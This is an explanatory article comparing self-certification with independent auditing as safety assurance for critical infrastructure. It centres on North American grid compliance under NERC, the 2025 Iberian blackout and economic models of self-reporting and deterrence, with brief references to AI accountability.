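# Independent auditing versus self-certification as safety assurance for critical infrastructure

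## What self-certification and independent auditing mean

Safety assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a hazardous installation meets its safety requirements. For critical infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines, dams and aviation, it takes two main forms: self-certification, in which the company that runs the installation reviews its own work and declares that it complies, and independent auditing, in which someone outside the company checks. Many regimes use both, and people disagree about how far a government should rely on a company's own declaration and whether relying on it less makes anyone safer. The same dispute has reached advanced AI systems, whose developers still do most of their own safety assessment.

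### Five ways to check one duty

A single duty from the electricity grid shows how self-certification and independent auditing differ. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, and equipment works properly only while voltage stays within a certain range. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces grid reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Under NERC's *Generator Operation for Maintaining Network Voltage Schedules*, in the version FERC approved in September 2017, a company operating a generator receives a voltage schedule from the transmission operator, the company that runs the high-voltage lines in the area. The schedule is either a target with a tolerance or a range. The generating company must stay within it or notify the transmission operator of the deviation.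 It must also keep its automatic voltage regulator, the device that adjusts the generator to hold voltage steady, switched on and in control. If the regulator goes out of service, the company must notify the transmission operator within 30 minutes, unless the regulator is back in service by then.

How would anyone outside the plant know that the company does all this?

*Self-certification* is a formal declaration by an operator or manufacturer that it meets a requirement, based on its own review. For example, an engineer checks the year's voltage records, and an executive signs a statement that the generator kept to its schedule. The term is a slight misnomer. In *Conformity assessment*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "certification" only for written assurance from an independent body. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for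 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the company's own version a "supplier's declaration of conformity".

A *self-report* is an operator's disclosure to its regulator of a violation it found itself. Suppose the engineer discovers that for nine days in March the voltage ran above the band and nobody phoned the transmission operator. The company self-reports if it tells the regulator before the regulator asks. Phoning the transmission operator in March would have been part of complying, not a self-report. Like self-certification, self-reporting depends on the company's honesty and on its noticing things, but it discloses a violation rather than attesting to compliance.

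In *peer review*, experts from other operators inspect the plant. Engineers from a few other generating companies might spend a week there, watch the control room handle a voltage alarm, and tell the managers what they would do differently.

An *independent audit* is a structured check of evidence against stated criteria by a body with no stake in the result. The auditor compares the voltage schedule with the plant's records and looks for gaps. NERC accepts evidence such as operator logs, phone logs and data from the plant's SCADA system, the software control rooms use to monitor and run equipment remotely. An outside firm hired by the company to do the audit is a *third party*, meaning it is neither the organization under review nor its customer or regulator. On the North American grid, the auditors come from regional bodies that NERC oversees, as FERC describes.

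*Inspection* means direct examination or testing of equipment or work, usually by a regulator, and may not involve reviewing records. For example, a state inspector at a power plant has the staff disturb the voltage and watches whether the generator responds.

Other arrangements build on these. Under *delegation*, a regulator hands its checking work to employees of the regulated company or to private bodies, so the company may be paying the person who signs for the government. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The operator usually writes it, and someone else looks for flaws in it. In a *back-check*, a second person repeats part of an auditor's work to find out whether the auditor reported truthfully.

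### What a grid has to do, and how one plant can fail its neighbors

A voltage schedule at one power station matters to everyone, not only the two companies involved, because of how grids work.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official account of the 2003 power failure in the American Northeast and Ontario, describes the basic tasks of grid operators. They must continuously balance generation against demand, balance reactive power to maintain voltage, keep lines from overheating, and keep the whole system stable.

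The first task is to control frequency. Grids store very little electricity, so generators have to produce what customers are using at each moment. When they produce too little, the spinning machines slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. If a large power station fails in one region, frequency falls across the whole interconnected system. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), training material from an association of grid engineers, describes the automatic controls that adjust generators' output according to the frequency they measure.

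Voltage is more local. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between machines and lines without doing useful work. A generator raises the voltage around it when it supplies reactive power and lowers that voltage when it absorbs reactive power. The transmission operator therefore needs plants in particular places to supply or absorb reactive power.

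Protection devices such as relays measure the current, voltage and frequency at each piece of equipment and disconnect it when a reading crosses a set limit. They have to disconnect a faulty line or generator within a fraction of a second, before it burns or spreads the fault. They also have to keep healthy equipment connected through a disturbance, because that is when losing it would harm the grid most. An owner who sets the limit too tight protects their own equipment but removes it from the grid when everyone else depends on it.

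The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 developed in under half a minute, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts around Granada disconnected. Some of them had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose. Overvoltage then tripped one group of generators after another, removing 727 megawatts in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. The loss of about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds made the frequency fall, and by 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic schemes that cut off customers to save the rest of the system operated in both countries, but they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

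Portugal had lost no generators until 12:33:18. A few seconds later it was dark along with Spain.

The grid operator's beliefs beforehand matter most for assurance. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, stated that it had planned that day, like any other, on the assumption that every generator met its legal obligations on voltage. Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in blaming the generators, and the expert panel later identified other causes too, including equipment that Red Eléctrica's own staff had to switch by hand. But the panel also found that some conventional generators had diverged from their reactive power requirements and that many protection settings diverged from the rules or from what the system needed. The trade outlet pv magazine reported that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what the generators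 supplied. A grid operator in that position relies on other companies to comply but cannot see whether they do, so it needs some method of assurance.

### What "independent" can mean

People who ask for independent checks may mean quite different things, and a checker can be independent in one respect but not in another.

Independence usually concerns who chooses and pays the auditor. If the generating company hires the auditor and can hire a different one next year, the auditor has an incentive to keep the company's business.

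Much less attention goes to what the checker may see. For the voltage duty, NERC has the company monitor voltage with the equipment already at the plant. If that equipment measures at some point other than the one in the schedule, the company converts the readings by its own method. NERC's drafters acknowledged that all such methods have technical problems and relied on the transmission operator's studies to account for the error. The company must keep most of its evidence for only the current and previous calendar year, although the enforcer can ask for other proof if the last audit was longer ago. So even an incorruptible auditor would depend on readings from the company's instruments, sometimes converted by the company's method, and could look back only as far as the company's records go. An inspector with a meter avoids some of these limits but sees only the day of the visit.

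It also matters who receives the findings. If only the plant manager sees a report, a faulty setting can get repaired, but the transmission operator goes on planning around a generator that may not respond. A report to the regulator can bring a penalty, and publication lets neighbors, insurers and customers judge for themselves. But companies may examine themselves less thoroughly if they have to publish the results. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration relayed this warning from industry groups in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, and accepted that it could well happen.

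ISO (2020) made one of these distinctions when it revised its vocabulary for this field and added "impartiality" and "independence" as separate terms. The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout shows why a single term is not enough. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel was led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, whose networks the blackout had not affected. But its 49 members included engineers from Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart, and three officials from the Spanish regulator. The panel had a legal mandate to investigate, but it relied on data supplied by many companies and would not vouch for the accuracy of that data. It published its findings in full and left questions of liability to national authorities. It was partly a peer review and partly a regulators' inquiry. Judging whether it was independent therefore requires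 looking separately at its leadership, membership, mandate, data, publication and role in deciding liability.

### The case for each method

Operators know their own systems and are always present. Control room staff at a power station can see its voltage at any hour, while an auditor visits for only a few days. Only the plant's staff could meet a 30-minute deadline for reporting that a device has gone out of service. NTIA likewise said that an AI company's assessment of itself benefits from its access to the relevant material, and that regularly measuring itself against set protocols tends to improve how it manages risk.

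Carnahan and Phelps say a company's declaration is generally enough when a failure would have minor consequences, suitable penalties exist for a false claim, or somebody can remove the faulty product from the market. They join these conditions with "and/or", so a regime need not meet them all. Grid failures can have serious consequences, and withdrawing a product can't undo a blackout, so self-certification for the grid has to rely on penalties. In Spain, ENTSO-E's panel found no economic consequence for a conventional generator whose reactive output did not follow the rule.

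An operator can also certify compliance in good faith and be wrong. *A Concerning Trend in VAR-002-4.1 R1 and R3* (Hattery, 2023) reviewed 32 breaches of the duties on automatic voltage control that had reached ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional enforcement bodies under NERC, since the start of 2020. Hattery, a lawyer there, found a recurring pattern in which staff took a generator offline for maintenance, restarted it in a hurry or from a vague checklist, and left the automatic control off. No alarm sounded, so it stayed off, sometimes for long periods. In several cases the company noticed only when it was already having trouble holding its voltage schedule. The 32 cases don't measure how common this is, and Hattery cautioned that volume alone does not indicate higher risk. But they do show that the operator's great advantage, constant presence, is worth little at a plant where nobody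 has set up the alarm.

Outside auditors have less reason than a company to overlook its faults. A company that finds a fault in its own plant has to pay for the repair, and may also lose revenue while the plant is down and pay a fine. Carnahan and Phelps write that third-party certification may give more confidence because the certifier has to be impartial and free of commercial and financial pressure. Whether certifiers meet that requirement is a factual question. NTIA thought that companies judging themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders, and it quoted one commenter who called self-certification by software developers "a clear conflict of interest". An outsider may also notice problems that the staff have stopped seeing, such as a missing step in a restart checklist.

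The outside methods have different strengths and weaknesses. Peers understand the technology better than most auditors, and on a shared grid they have an interest in catching a neighbor's lapses, which can black out their own customers. But they may be lenient because their own plants will be reviewed next. Inspectors get the most direct evidence of physical conditions. However, Carnahan and Phelps point out that inspection generally demonstrates conformity only for the items examined or the batch they came from, and that it often rests on professional judgment. Its findings can also go out of date quickly, as when an automatic regulator passes inspection but is left off after a careless restart two days later.

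### The claim under test

Many writers on regulation hold that moving from internal certification to independent checks makes systems safer. In an argument about AI, NTIA stated flatly, "Independent evaluations have proven to be necessary in other domains," but cited no study for that sentence. One would look for the proof in domains such as power grids, aircraft, pipelines and dams.

The claim that moving from self-certification to independent auditing makes critical infrastructure safer is imprecise. "Moving" could mean replacing a company's own checks with outside ones or adding outside checks to them. NTIA wanted both kinds and expected self-assessments to be the starting point for independent ones. "Independent" could refer to payment, access or disclosure. "Safer" should mean fewer blackouts, crashes and leaks, but much of what regulators count is violations.

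Violation counts are the easiest evidence to get, but they are easy to misread because they include only the violations that somebody found and recorded. If the count doubles after a regulator brings in outside auditors, the plants may be committing more violations or the auditors may be looking harder, and the count alone cannot show which. Compliance records are more useful for learning how violations were discovered and how long they lasted.

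Theory starts from assumptions about what companies and auditors want. Researchers can use it to identify the conditions under which a company gains from a false declaration or an auditor gains from being lenient, but not to determine how often those conditions hold at real plants.

The best evidence of cause and effect is a randomized experiment, in which researchers assign firms by lot to different kinds of check. Any other differences between the firms are then due to chance, so a clear difference in results comes from the checks. But such experiments are practical only with many similar sites and an outcome that occurs often enough to count, and a national grid has neither.

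Statistical studies of working regimes are more realistic because they cover real regulators and sometimes real accidents. But regulators tend to send inspectors where they expect problems, so the plants with the most inspections may also have the most accidents, even if every inspection helps. Researchers can correct for this, and a study's reliability depends on how well they do so. Major failures are also rare, so even a sound study may have few to analyze.

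Inquiries after a disaster provide the most detailed evidence about a single case. Investigators can establish who checked what, what they missed, and sometimes what they knew and kept quiet about. But inquiries follow failures, so a check that prevents a blackout does not lead to an inquiry. The Iberian panel could establish that generators had diverged from their requirements. It is harder to establish whether an outside auditor would have caught this in time, because no such audit took place.

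## How compliance is checked on the North American grid

Power companies in the United States must undergo outside audits, and the maximum fine for breaking a reliability standard exceeds a million dollars a day. This makes the grid a natural model for anyone who wants outside checks in another industry, but the auditors do only part of the checking themselves. They also have companies certify their own compliance, expect them to report their own violations, and consider how well a company checks itself when deciding how closely to examine it.

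### From Congress to the power plant

NERC's reliability standards were still voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout. Congress changed that in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which provides for an "electric reliability organization", a private body that writes standards and enforces them under federal supervision. A standard binds the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage system once FERC approves it. The private body can then enforce it subject to FERC's oversight, or FERC can do so directly (FERC, 2026). FERC issued its rules for this arrangement in February 2006 and later certified NERC as the electric reliability organization.

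FERC can approve a proposed standard, send it back, or order NERC to produce one on a given subject, but it can't write the text itself. In July 2026, FERC directed NERC to file standards for data centers and similar users (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads*). By mid-October, the drafts had passed a final ballot (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more and connect at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC's board and federal regulators still had to approve them.

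NERC delegates most of the monitoring to six regional entities, private bodies that each cover part of the continent, and oversees their work. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year Report* (2025) lists two parts of this oversight: monitoring regional audits and reviewing how the regions screen and close cases. The workforce is small for the job. Just over 260 compliance staff from NERC and the regions attended their annual workshop in April 2025, while the western region alone had 492 registered companies in the United States a year later.

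Electricity customers pay for this oversight. NERC and the regional entities draw up budgets, FERC approves them, and the utilities that serve customers collect the money. A generating company therefore can't choose or replace its auditor, and the auditors are independent in the sense that the companies they audit don't hire or pay them.

### The monitoring tools

The regional entities all work from NERC's Rules of Procedure, which give them several ways to learn whether a company complies.

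An *audit* takes the most work. The regional entity gives notice, usually about three months ahead, names the requirements the audit will cover and asks for evidence. The auditors sample records, interview staff and may visit the site. The regional entity audits companies that operate transmission systems or balance supply and demand across an area at least every three years. Other companies, including most owners of generators, have no fixed cycle and may go much longer between audits.

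A *spot check* is a narrower audit at shorter notice, often covering one or two requirements. A regional entity may order one after an incident or to verify something a company has reported or certified.

For *self-certification*, the regional entity picks the requirements and the period that a company must certify. It can also ask for supporting evidence, which makes the process somewhat more like an audit by mail. Companies used to get more warning in some regions than in others. In *Changes to MRO Compliance Self-Certifications*, Syring explained that MRO, the regional entity for much of the Midwest, would stop listing the requirements it planned to cover in the following year. Since the end of 2025, its schedule has given only the dates. Syring presented the change as a way to make the regions more consistent, but it also means that a company can no longer work on the announced requirements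 and neglect the rest.

A company can submit a *self-report* at any time. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) instructs companies in the mid-Atlantic and Great Lakes region to report any new violation immediately through Align, the software that NERC and the regions share. Under *self-logging*, a company that has shown it can find and fix its own problems may instead keep a list of minor violations and submit it periodically. The regional entity normally closes those cases without a penalty.

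*Investigations* are the least common way to check compliance. They usually follow a serious disturbance or a complaint, and investigators can pursue evidence beyond the requirements on an audit list.

Companies also file data routinely. In April 2026, for example, transmission owners in ReliabilityFirst's region had to submit quarterly figures on outages caused by vegetation. These filings begin with the company's own account, as do self-certifications, self-reports and self-logs.

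### How a risk rating steers the checks

NERC and the regions can't audit everything, so they first assess how much harm each company could do to the grid, which they call *inherent risk*. It depends on factors such as the company's size, location and equipment. A company that controls a major transmission corridor rates high even if its staff never make a mistake, while the owner of one small plant usually rates low.

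The regional entity then considers the company's internal controls, which are the alarms, checklists, reviews and training it uses to prevent or catch errors. The risk that remains after these controls is called *residual risk*. A high-risk company with good controls may get fewer or narrower audits than a similar company with poor ones. In February 2026, ReliabilityFirst told companies that NERC had published a guide to how the regions understand and assess these controls. The regions and NERC also agree each year on which dangers to emphasize. Texas RE, the regional entity for most of Texas, weighs those priorities against each company's inherent risk and past performance, according to its *2026 CMEP IP Update*. NERC and the regions later revised the 2026 list to add how operators give and receive instructions.

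The table below gives a rough picture of the result for WECC, the regional entity for the western United States and parts of Canada and Mexico. It comes from WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (May 2026) and lists the risks that WECC emphasized over the previous 12 months and the inherent-risk ratings of the companies on which it used each tool.

| Risk | Audits and spot checks | Self-certification |
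|---|---|---|
| Managing and maintaining cyber systems | High, medium, low | High, medium, low |
| Controlling who has access | High, medium | None |
| Identifying critical assets and systems | High | High, medium, low |
| Emergency operations planning | High, low | High, medium, low |
| Physical protection | Medium, low | High, medium, low |

On the western grid, self-certification extends beyond small firms. For four of the five risks in the table, WECC had companies of every rating self-certify, including those that could do the most damage. On physical protection, high-risk companies appear only in the self-certification column. The table covers only priorities, so WECC may still have audited those companies on that subject. On the fifth risk, access control, WECC concentrated its audits on companies with high and medium ratings.

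### One voltage violation from discovery to penalty

The voltage standard, VAR-002, shows how these tools and the enforcement process work together. Suppose a company restarts a generator on March 3 after maintenance and leaves its automatic voltage regulator off, a pattern Hattery found repeatedly. No alarm sounds, but on March 12 the control room has trouble holding the voltage schedule, and an engineer finds that the regulator is off.

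The operator's log records the time of the restart, the plant's control software shows the regulator's status over the nine days, and the phone log has no call to the transmission operator within 30 minutes. The company has probably broken two of the standard's requirements.

The engineer switches the regulator on, and the company files a self-report in Align with the dates, the cause and its plan for preventing a repeat. Since early 2025, companies and regional entities have also been able to choose from a standard list of causes, which lets NERC look for patterns across cases. If the company had permission to self-log and judged the risk minor, it could record the case on its log instead of filing a self-report.

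Staff at the regional entity screen the report, ask for records and decide whether a violation occurred. They then rate the risk as minimal, moderate or serious. The rating is based on the harm the violation could have caused, so it depends on the size of the plant and whether nearby plants could have supported the voltage. A nine-day violation might be rated minimal at a small plant in a strong part of the network but higher at a large plant during a heat wave.

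The next step is *mitigation*, which means repairing both the immediate fault and its cause. The company might install an alarm and add a line to its restart checklist. It then certifies that it has finished, and the regional entity can ask for proof. Enforcement therefore relies partly on self-certification, even when an outside auditor discovered the violation.

Most minimal-risk cases end as "compliance exceptions", which are recorded without a penalty. A second track, "find, fix, track and report", also carries no penalty and can cover somewhat more serious cases. For violations that deserve a fine, the regional entity usually negotiates a settlement, which NERC files with FERC and FERC can review. Section 215 requires a penalty to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take into account the company's efforts to fix it promptly.

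The maximum penalty is a poor guide to what companies pay. *NERC Category 2 wake-up call* (2026), a pv magazine USA article with the urgent tone of a sales pitch, put it at $1.54 million per violation per day. RTO Insider, a trade publication, reported that Georgia Power agreed to pay $175,000 in a FERC-approved settlement with SERC, the southeastern regional entity. That is about a ninth of one day's maximum for one violation. A single settlement can't establish the typical fine. The pv magazine article also suggests that years of dealing with regulators can cost a company as much as the penalty.

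### What the 2025 figures can and cannot show

NERC published its annual report for 2025 early in 2026. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that the backlog of open violations fell by nearly 50 percent in 2025. Five of the critical infrastructure protection standards, which cover cybersecurity and the physical security of control systems, accounted for more than 800 violations. Among the standards on grid operations and planning, the one with the most reported violations, which covers maintenance of protection systems, accounted for only 89.

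VAR-002 is in the second group, so it can have at most 89 recorded cases across all six regions. Even so, WECC lists it among the ten most reported standards in the West.

The gap between security and operations violations is weak evidence of which kind is more dangerous. Security standards contain many small, recurring duties, such as checking for software patches on a fixed schedule or removing a departed employee's access on time, so a large utility has thousands of chances a year to miss one. A generator's voltage regulator is either on or off, and one long failure counts as one violation. The backlog fell because regional staff cleared old cases faster than new ones arrived, which could happen even in a year when companies broke more rules than before.

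For years, companies have found most of the recorded violations themselves, and most cases have posed minimal risk and ended without a fine. NERC's supporters can read the large share of self-found violations as a sign that companies look for their own mistakes and admit them, while critics can read it as a sign that audits find little.

The share alone can't settle this, because it leaves out violations that nobody found. Suppose companies report 90 violations in a year and auditors find another 10. The self-found share is 90 percent if there were only 100 violations in all and the auditors caught everything the companies had missed. It is also 90 percent if there were 500, in which case the companies caught fewer than a fifth and the auditors caught 10 of the remaining 410.

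Auditors could tell them apart by examining a random sample of plants without knowing what the companies had reported. If the auditors found 20 violations and the companies had already reported 15 of them, companies would appear to catch about three-quarters of violations. That estimate could be too high, because auditors and companies mostly read the same logs, and both would miss a violation that left no trace there.

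Audits also affect the self-discovered share indirectly. A company that expects auditors in three months has good reason to search its own files first, because a self-report can earn it a lower penalty. NERC would count any violation the company found as self-discovered, even though the audit notice prompted the search. The lower penalty and the chance of getting caught otherwise are both central to the economic theory of self-reporting.

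Trends have the same problem. WECC found that self-reports under the security standards had risen 50 percent in four years, with clear increases in those about patching and physical security. It lists several factors that affect such numbers, including the strength of companies' controls, new versions of standards, and a single problem that affects several related companies. NERC and the regions had also chosen patching and physical security as areas of focus for 2026. They may have done so because reports were rising, or companies may have reported more because regulators were paying attention to these areas.

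FERC's staff also conduct their own security audits, which provide a partial cross-check. *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*, a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, reports that most of the procedures the staff examined in fiscal 2025 met the standards but that some potential violations and security risks remained. This suggests that audits find some problems that companies miss. But the audits are confidential, and the summary's "most" and "some" are too vague to establish a rate.

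### WECC's self-certifications in 2026

WECC gave self-certification a prominent place in its work for 2026. In February, it announced that companies had to certify their 2025 compliance on physical security, preparation for extreme weather, and changes in the mix of power plants. WECC said that self-certification complements its other tools by encouraging companies to audit themselves and keep improving, and it promised to review the answers.

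By May, WECC had found that many companies had weak controls over outside contractors and suppliers in their protection of lower-impact cyber systems. It also had recommendations on cold weather, covering how companies calculate the extreme temperature a plant must withstand, how they maintain and test equipment for it, and whether their training works. WECC sent these to the companies concerned and planned to cover them in public outreach.

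This is good evidence that self-certification can turn up useful information when somebody reads the answers critically. It is weaker evidence about whether companies certify honestly, because WECC didn't say how many had wrongly declared compliance, and some of the weaknesses may not have been violations at the time. According to ReliabilityFirst, the version of the security standard that WECC cited on contractors took effect only on April 1, 2026, after the year the companies were certifying. WECC may have caught these problems before they became breaches.

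Self-certification works less well when a company doesn't understand its duties. WECC described an unnamed company with a limited grasp of its obligations, incomplete processes and missing or outdated documents. Even honest staff can't reliably certify compliance in that position. Other companies don't provide the data WECC requests, and in the first part of 2026 it took formal action over this three times.

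### The critique of industry self-regulation

In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024), law professors Joshua Macey, Shelley Welton and Hannah Wiseman make a more fundamental criticism of the arrangement. They describe NERC as one of the country's most important examples of industry self-regulation. They think this may have made sense when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the electricity business. But they argue that it suits the industry poorly now that many kinds of company compete and wind and solar power are displacing older plants, because the incumbents who know most about the grid also have commercial interests in how the rules treat their rivals. The professors want more direct government oversight.

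The boards of the regional entities give this argument some support. The new directors named in ReliabilityFirst's *Impact Report 2025* include the president of AEP Transmission, the president of transmission at FirstEnergy and a vice president of Exelon, all from large utility groups. ReliabilityFirst monitors compliance with NERC's standards in the region where these utilities operate. Amazon's head of energy policy also joined the board, shortly before NERC began to draft rules for large data centers. Section 215 permits such appointments because it allows a regional entity's board to be independent, balanced among industry interests, or a mixture of the two.

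This doesn't show that any director has ever softened an audit. Regional entity employees conduct the audits, and NERC and FERC can review their work. But a regional entity has some stake in the result when some of its directors come from the companies it audits, even though those companies can't dismiss it.

Defenders of the system argue that grid engineering is specialized and the companies employ most of the people who understand it, so a government agency writing standards alone might write bad ones. Congress accepted that argument in section 215, which requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. Congress also required NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates. NERC has defended closing low-risk cases without penalties, and RTO Insider quoted its view that the two programs for such cases "are meeting the commission's expectations". FERC has praised the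 programs too. These statements address whether NERC follows FERC's wishes, but not the professors' doubt that FERC asks for enough.

NERC's record on speed partly supports each side. In 2021, a fault near Odessa, Texas, exposed a weakness in how solar plants respond to disturbances. FERC ordered NERC to improve the standards for such plants in October 2023, but many smaller plants did not have to register until May 2026, and a new standard on staying connected through disturbances did not take effect until October 2026. For data centers, by contrast, a ballot succeeded less than three months after FERC's order. NERC can evidently act quickly under federal pressure, which supports the professors' view that the pressure matters.

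### Solar, wind and battery plants

The plants that registered in 2026 are hard to oversee with a system that rates companies one at a time. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through *inverters*, electronic devices that convert their output to alternating current. Software settings control how an inverter responds when voltage or frequency moves outside its normal range. If many plants share a bad setting, they can all disconnect at once.

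At Odessa, a fault that involved 192 megawatts led to the loss of 1,100 megawatts of solar power, some of it at plants 200 miles away, according to pv magazine USA. A company with one small solar farm poses little risk by itself and may go a long time without an audit. But if fifty such companies have the same defect, together they can pose a large risk that their individual ratings will not show.

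The new rules cover inverter-based plants that have a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or higher. WECC alone processed 144 new companies. NERC and the regions planned advisory sessions for owners new to NERC's rules. To register owners, ReliabilityFirst asked for forms, interconnection agreements, wiring diagrams and the manufacturers' data sheets for the inverters. These documents describe what the owner bought and how it connects to the grid, but not the settings a technician later installed.

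An independent engineer with no stake in the plant could address that gap by reading the settings from the inverters and comparing them with the standard and with the computer model that the owner gave to the grid operator. This could catch a problem that the owner may not know about and that a paper audit could easily miss. The checks would also add cost at small plants, and their results could go out of date with the next software update. If the owners hired the engineers, this would bring back the conflict of interest that the present funding system avoids.

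Firms that sell compliance services to these plants would profit from such a requirement, so their support for it is weak evidence. Comparing how many verified and unverified plants dropped off the grid in the same disturbance would be more persuasive.

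## What theory says about trusting a self-report or an auditor

Economists have built simple models of companies that might hide a breach and of auditors who might help them. With numbers filled in, these models can be used to calculate how large fines or how frequent inspections must be to make honesty more profitable than hiding the breach.

### When breaking a rule pays

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which a fine is simply a cost of doing business. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, surveyed the work that grew out of it. A company obeys a rule if obeying costs no more than the fine it can expect for disobeying:

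inspection rate × detection rate × fine ≥ saving from the breach

Suppose a generating company can save $200,000 a year by skipping maintenance on its protection relays. The fine is $1 million, and a visiting inspector notices the breach 80% of the time. To remove the incentive to skip maintenance, the regulator has to inspect at least one plant in four each year, because at that rate the expected fine (0.25 × 0.8 × $1 million) equals the $200,000 saved. If the fine were only $175,000, the amount Georgia Power agreed to pay in its settlement, no amount of inspection would remove that incentive.

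A regulator with few inspectors would therefore like to raise the fine. With a fine of $10 million, inspecting one plant in forty would be enough to deter the breach. But the law often caps fines, and no company can pay more than it owns. In this example, a company worth less than $250,000 would still gain from the breach even if it were inspected every year. Heyes cites evidence that large American corporations have put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which limits what a regulator can collect.

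Companies can also make their plants harder to inspect. A factory can add clean but useless equipment to occupy inspectors, or buy the surrounding land so that inspectors have to take their first readings from farther away. If such tactics cut the detection rate from 80% to 40%, the regulator has to inspect half the plants instead of a quarter. More frequent inspections also give companies more reason to use these tactics, so Heyes recommends fewer and more thorough inspections than the simple formula suggests.

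The formula does not easily explain why companies comply as much as they do. In an average year, Connecticut's environmental regulators recorded about 800 violations and issued fines for 21 of them, averaging $221 each. That comes to less than $6 per known violation, yet companies seemed to comply most of the time. Bad data may explain part of this, since regulators usually count a plant as compliant until they prove otherwise. According to a 1979 government estimate cited by Heyes, only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

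The economist Winston Harrington proposed another explanation in 1988. Suppose compliance costs a company $200,000 a year, the largest legal fine is $120,000, and inspectors come every year and catch every breach. If the regulator fines every breach, the company pays $120,000 a year and never complies. Now suppose the regulator keeps two lists. A company on the lenient list pays nothing for a breach but moves to the strict list, where a breach costs $120,000 and a clean inspection returns it to the lenient list. The company now spends least by complying every second year, when it is on the strict list. This costs it an average of $100,000 a year, and the regulator never collects a fine.

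NERC's practice of closing minor cases without a penalty could work like this, provided companies expect much harsher treatment if they repeat the violation. So small fines don't prove that deterrence is weak.

These theories treat a company as a single decision-maker who knows the odds and cares only about money. In a real power company, the shareholders pay the fine, while the technician who skipped the maintenance may never hear of it. Companies also have reasons unrelated to regulators to maintain relays, such as protecting an expensive generator, but those reasons are weaker when the damage would fall mostly on the neighbors.

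### What a confession should cost

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a company that can report its own breach and pay a smaller but certain penalty. In the relay example, a company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $200,000. If the penalty for confessing is $200,000 or slightly less, the company does at least as well by confessing. Breaking the rule still costs about as much as before, so deterrence is about the same.

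Self-reporting saves the regulator work because plants that confess don't need to be inspected. Suppose 40 plants out of 100 break the rule because doing so saves each of them more than $200,000. Without self-reporting, the regulator inspects 25 of the 100. With self-reporting, the 40 violators confess and the regulator inspects a quarter of the other 60, which is 15 plants.

The economist Arun Malik independently built a related model in 1993. Heyes summarizes its main result as fewer audits but more frequent punishment. In the relay example, self-reporting makes punishment more frequent because all five violators pay $200,000, instead of one in five paying $1 million.

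But the regulator has to process all those cases. Suppose an inspection costs $32,000. Each confession spares the regulator a one-in-four chance of having to make that inspection, which saves $8,000 on average. But the regulator now handles five cases where it used to handle one. If a case costs more than $10,000 to process, self-reporting costs the regulator more than it saves. Kaplow and Shavell used similar reasoning to explain why nobody asks drivers to report their own illegal turns. It also helps explain why NERC allows self-logging of minor violations.

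The scheme fails if the regulator inspects too few of the plants that stay silent. Suppose it relies on confessions and inspects only one silent plant in ten. Silence then has an expected cost of $80,000, so a company that minimizes its expected costs won't pay $200,000 to confess. The regulator could cut the penalty for confessing to $80,000, but then any company that saves more than that by breaking the rule would profit from doing so. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing*, a 2000 discussion paper on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), likewise concluded that self-policing reduces inspection costs but can't eliminate them.

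Kaplow and Shavell also found that, when breaches differ in severity, the regulator should inspect most often the companies that report no breach and least often those that report the worst. In their model, a self-certified declaration of full compliance is equivalent to reporting no breach. If a regulator accepts these declarations and investigates only the companies that admit something, every company has a reason to declare full compliance. But the model assumes that each company commits at most one kind of breach. Real regulators have good reason to visit a plant that confesses, because one fault may point to others.

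Raising the fine for a breach can leave more breaches uncorrected. Heyes describes a model by John Livernois and C. J. McKenna in which a pollution-control machine can come unplugged, by accident or on purpose, and a company that reports this has to plug it back in. If the penalty for a reported breach is too heavy, companies keep quiet and more machines stay unplugged. An automatic voltage regulator left off after a restart is a very similar case. The enforcement agency wants the owner to report the lapse and switch the device on, which may require a light penalty for the lapse and a heavy one for concealing it.

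A company can report only the breaches it knows about, and it may prefer not to look for them. Suppose a search of a plant's relay records costs $20,000. If the search finds a breach, the company reports it and pays a $200,000 fine. If the company doesn't search, its expected fine for the same breach is also $200,000, so it saves $20,000 and nobody repairs the relay. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyzes this problem and proposes that the fine should depend on how hard the company looked.

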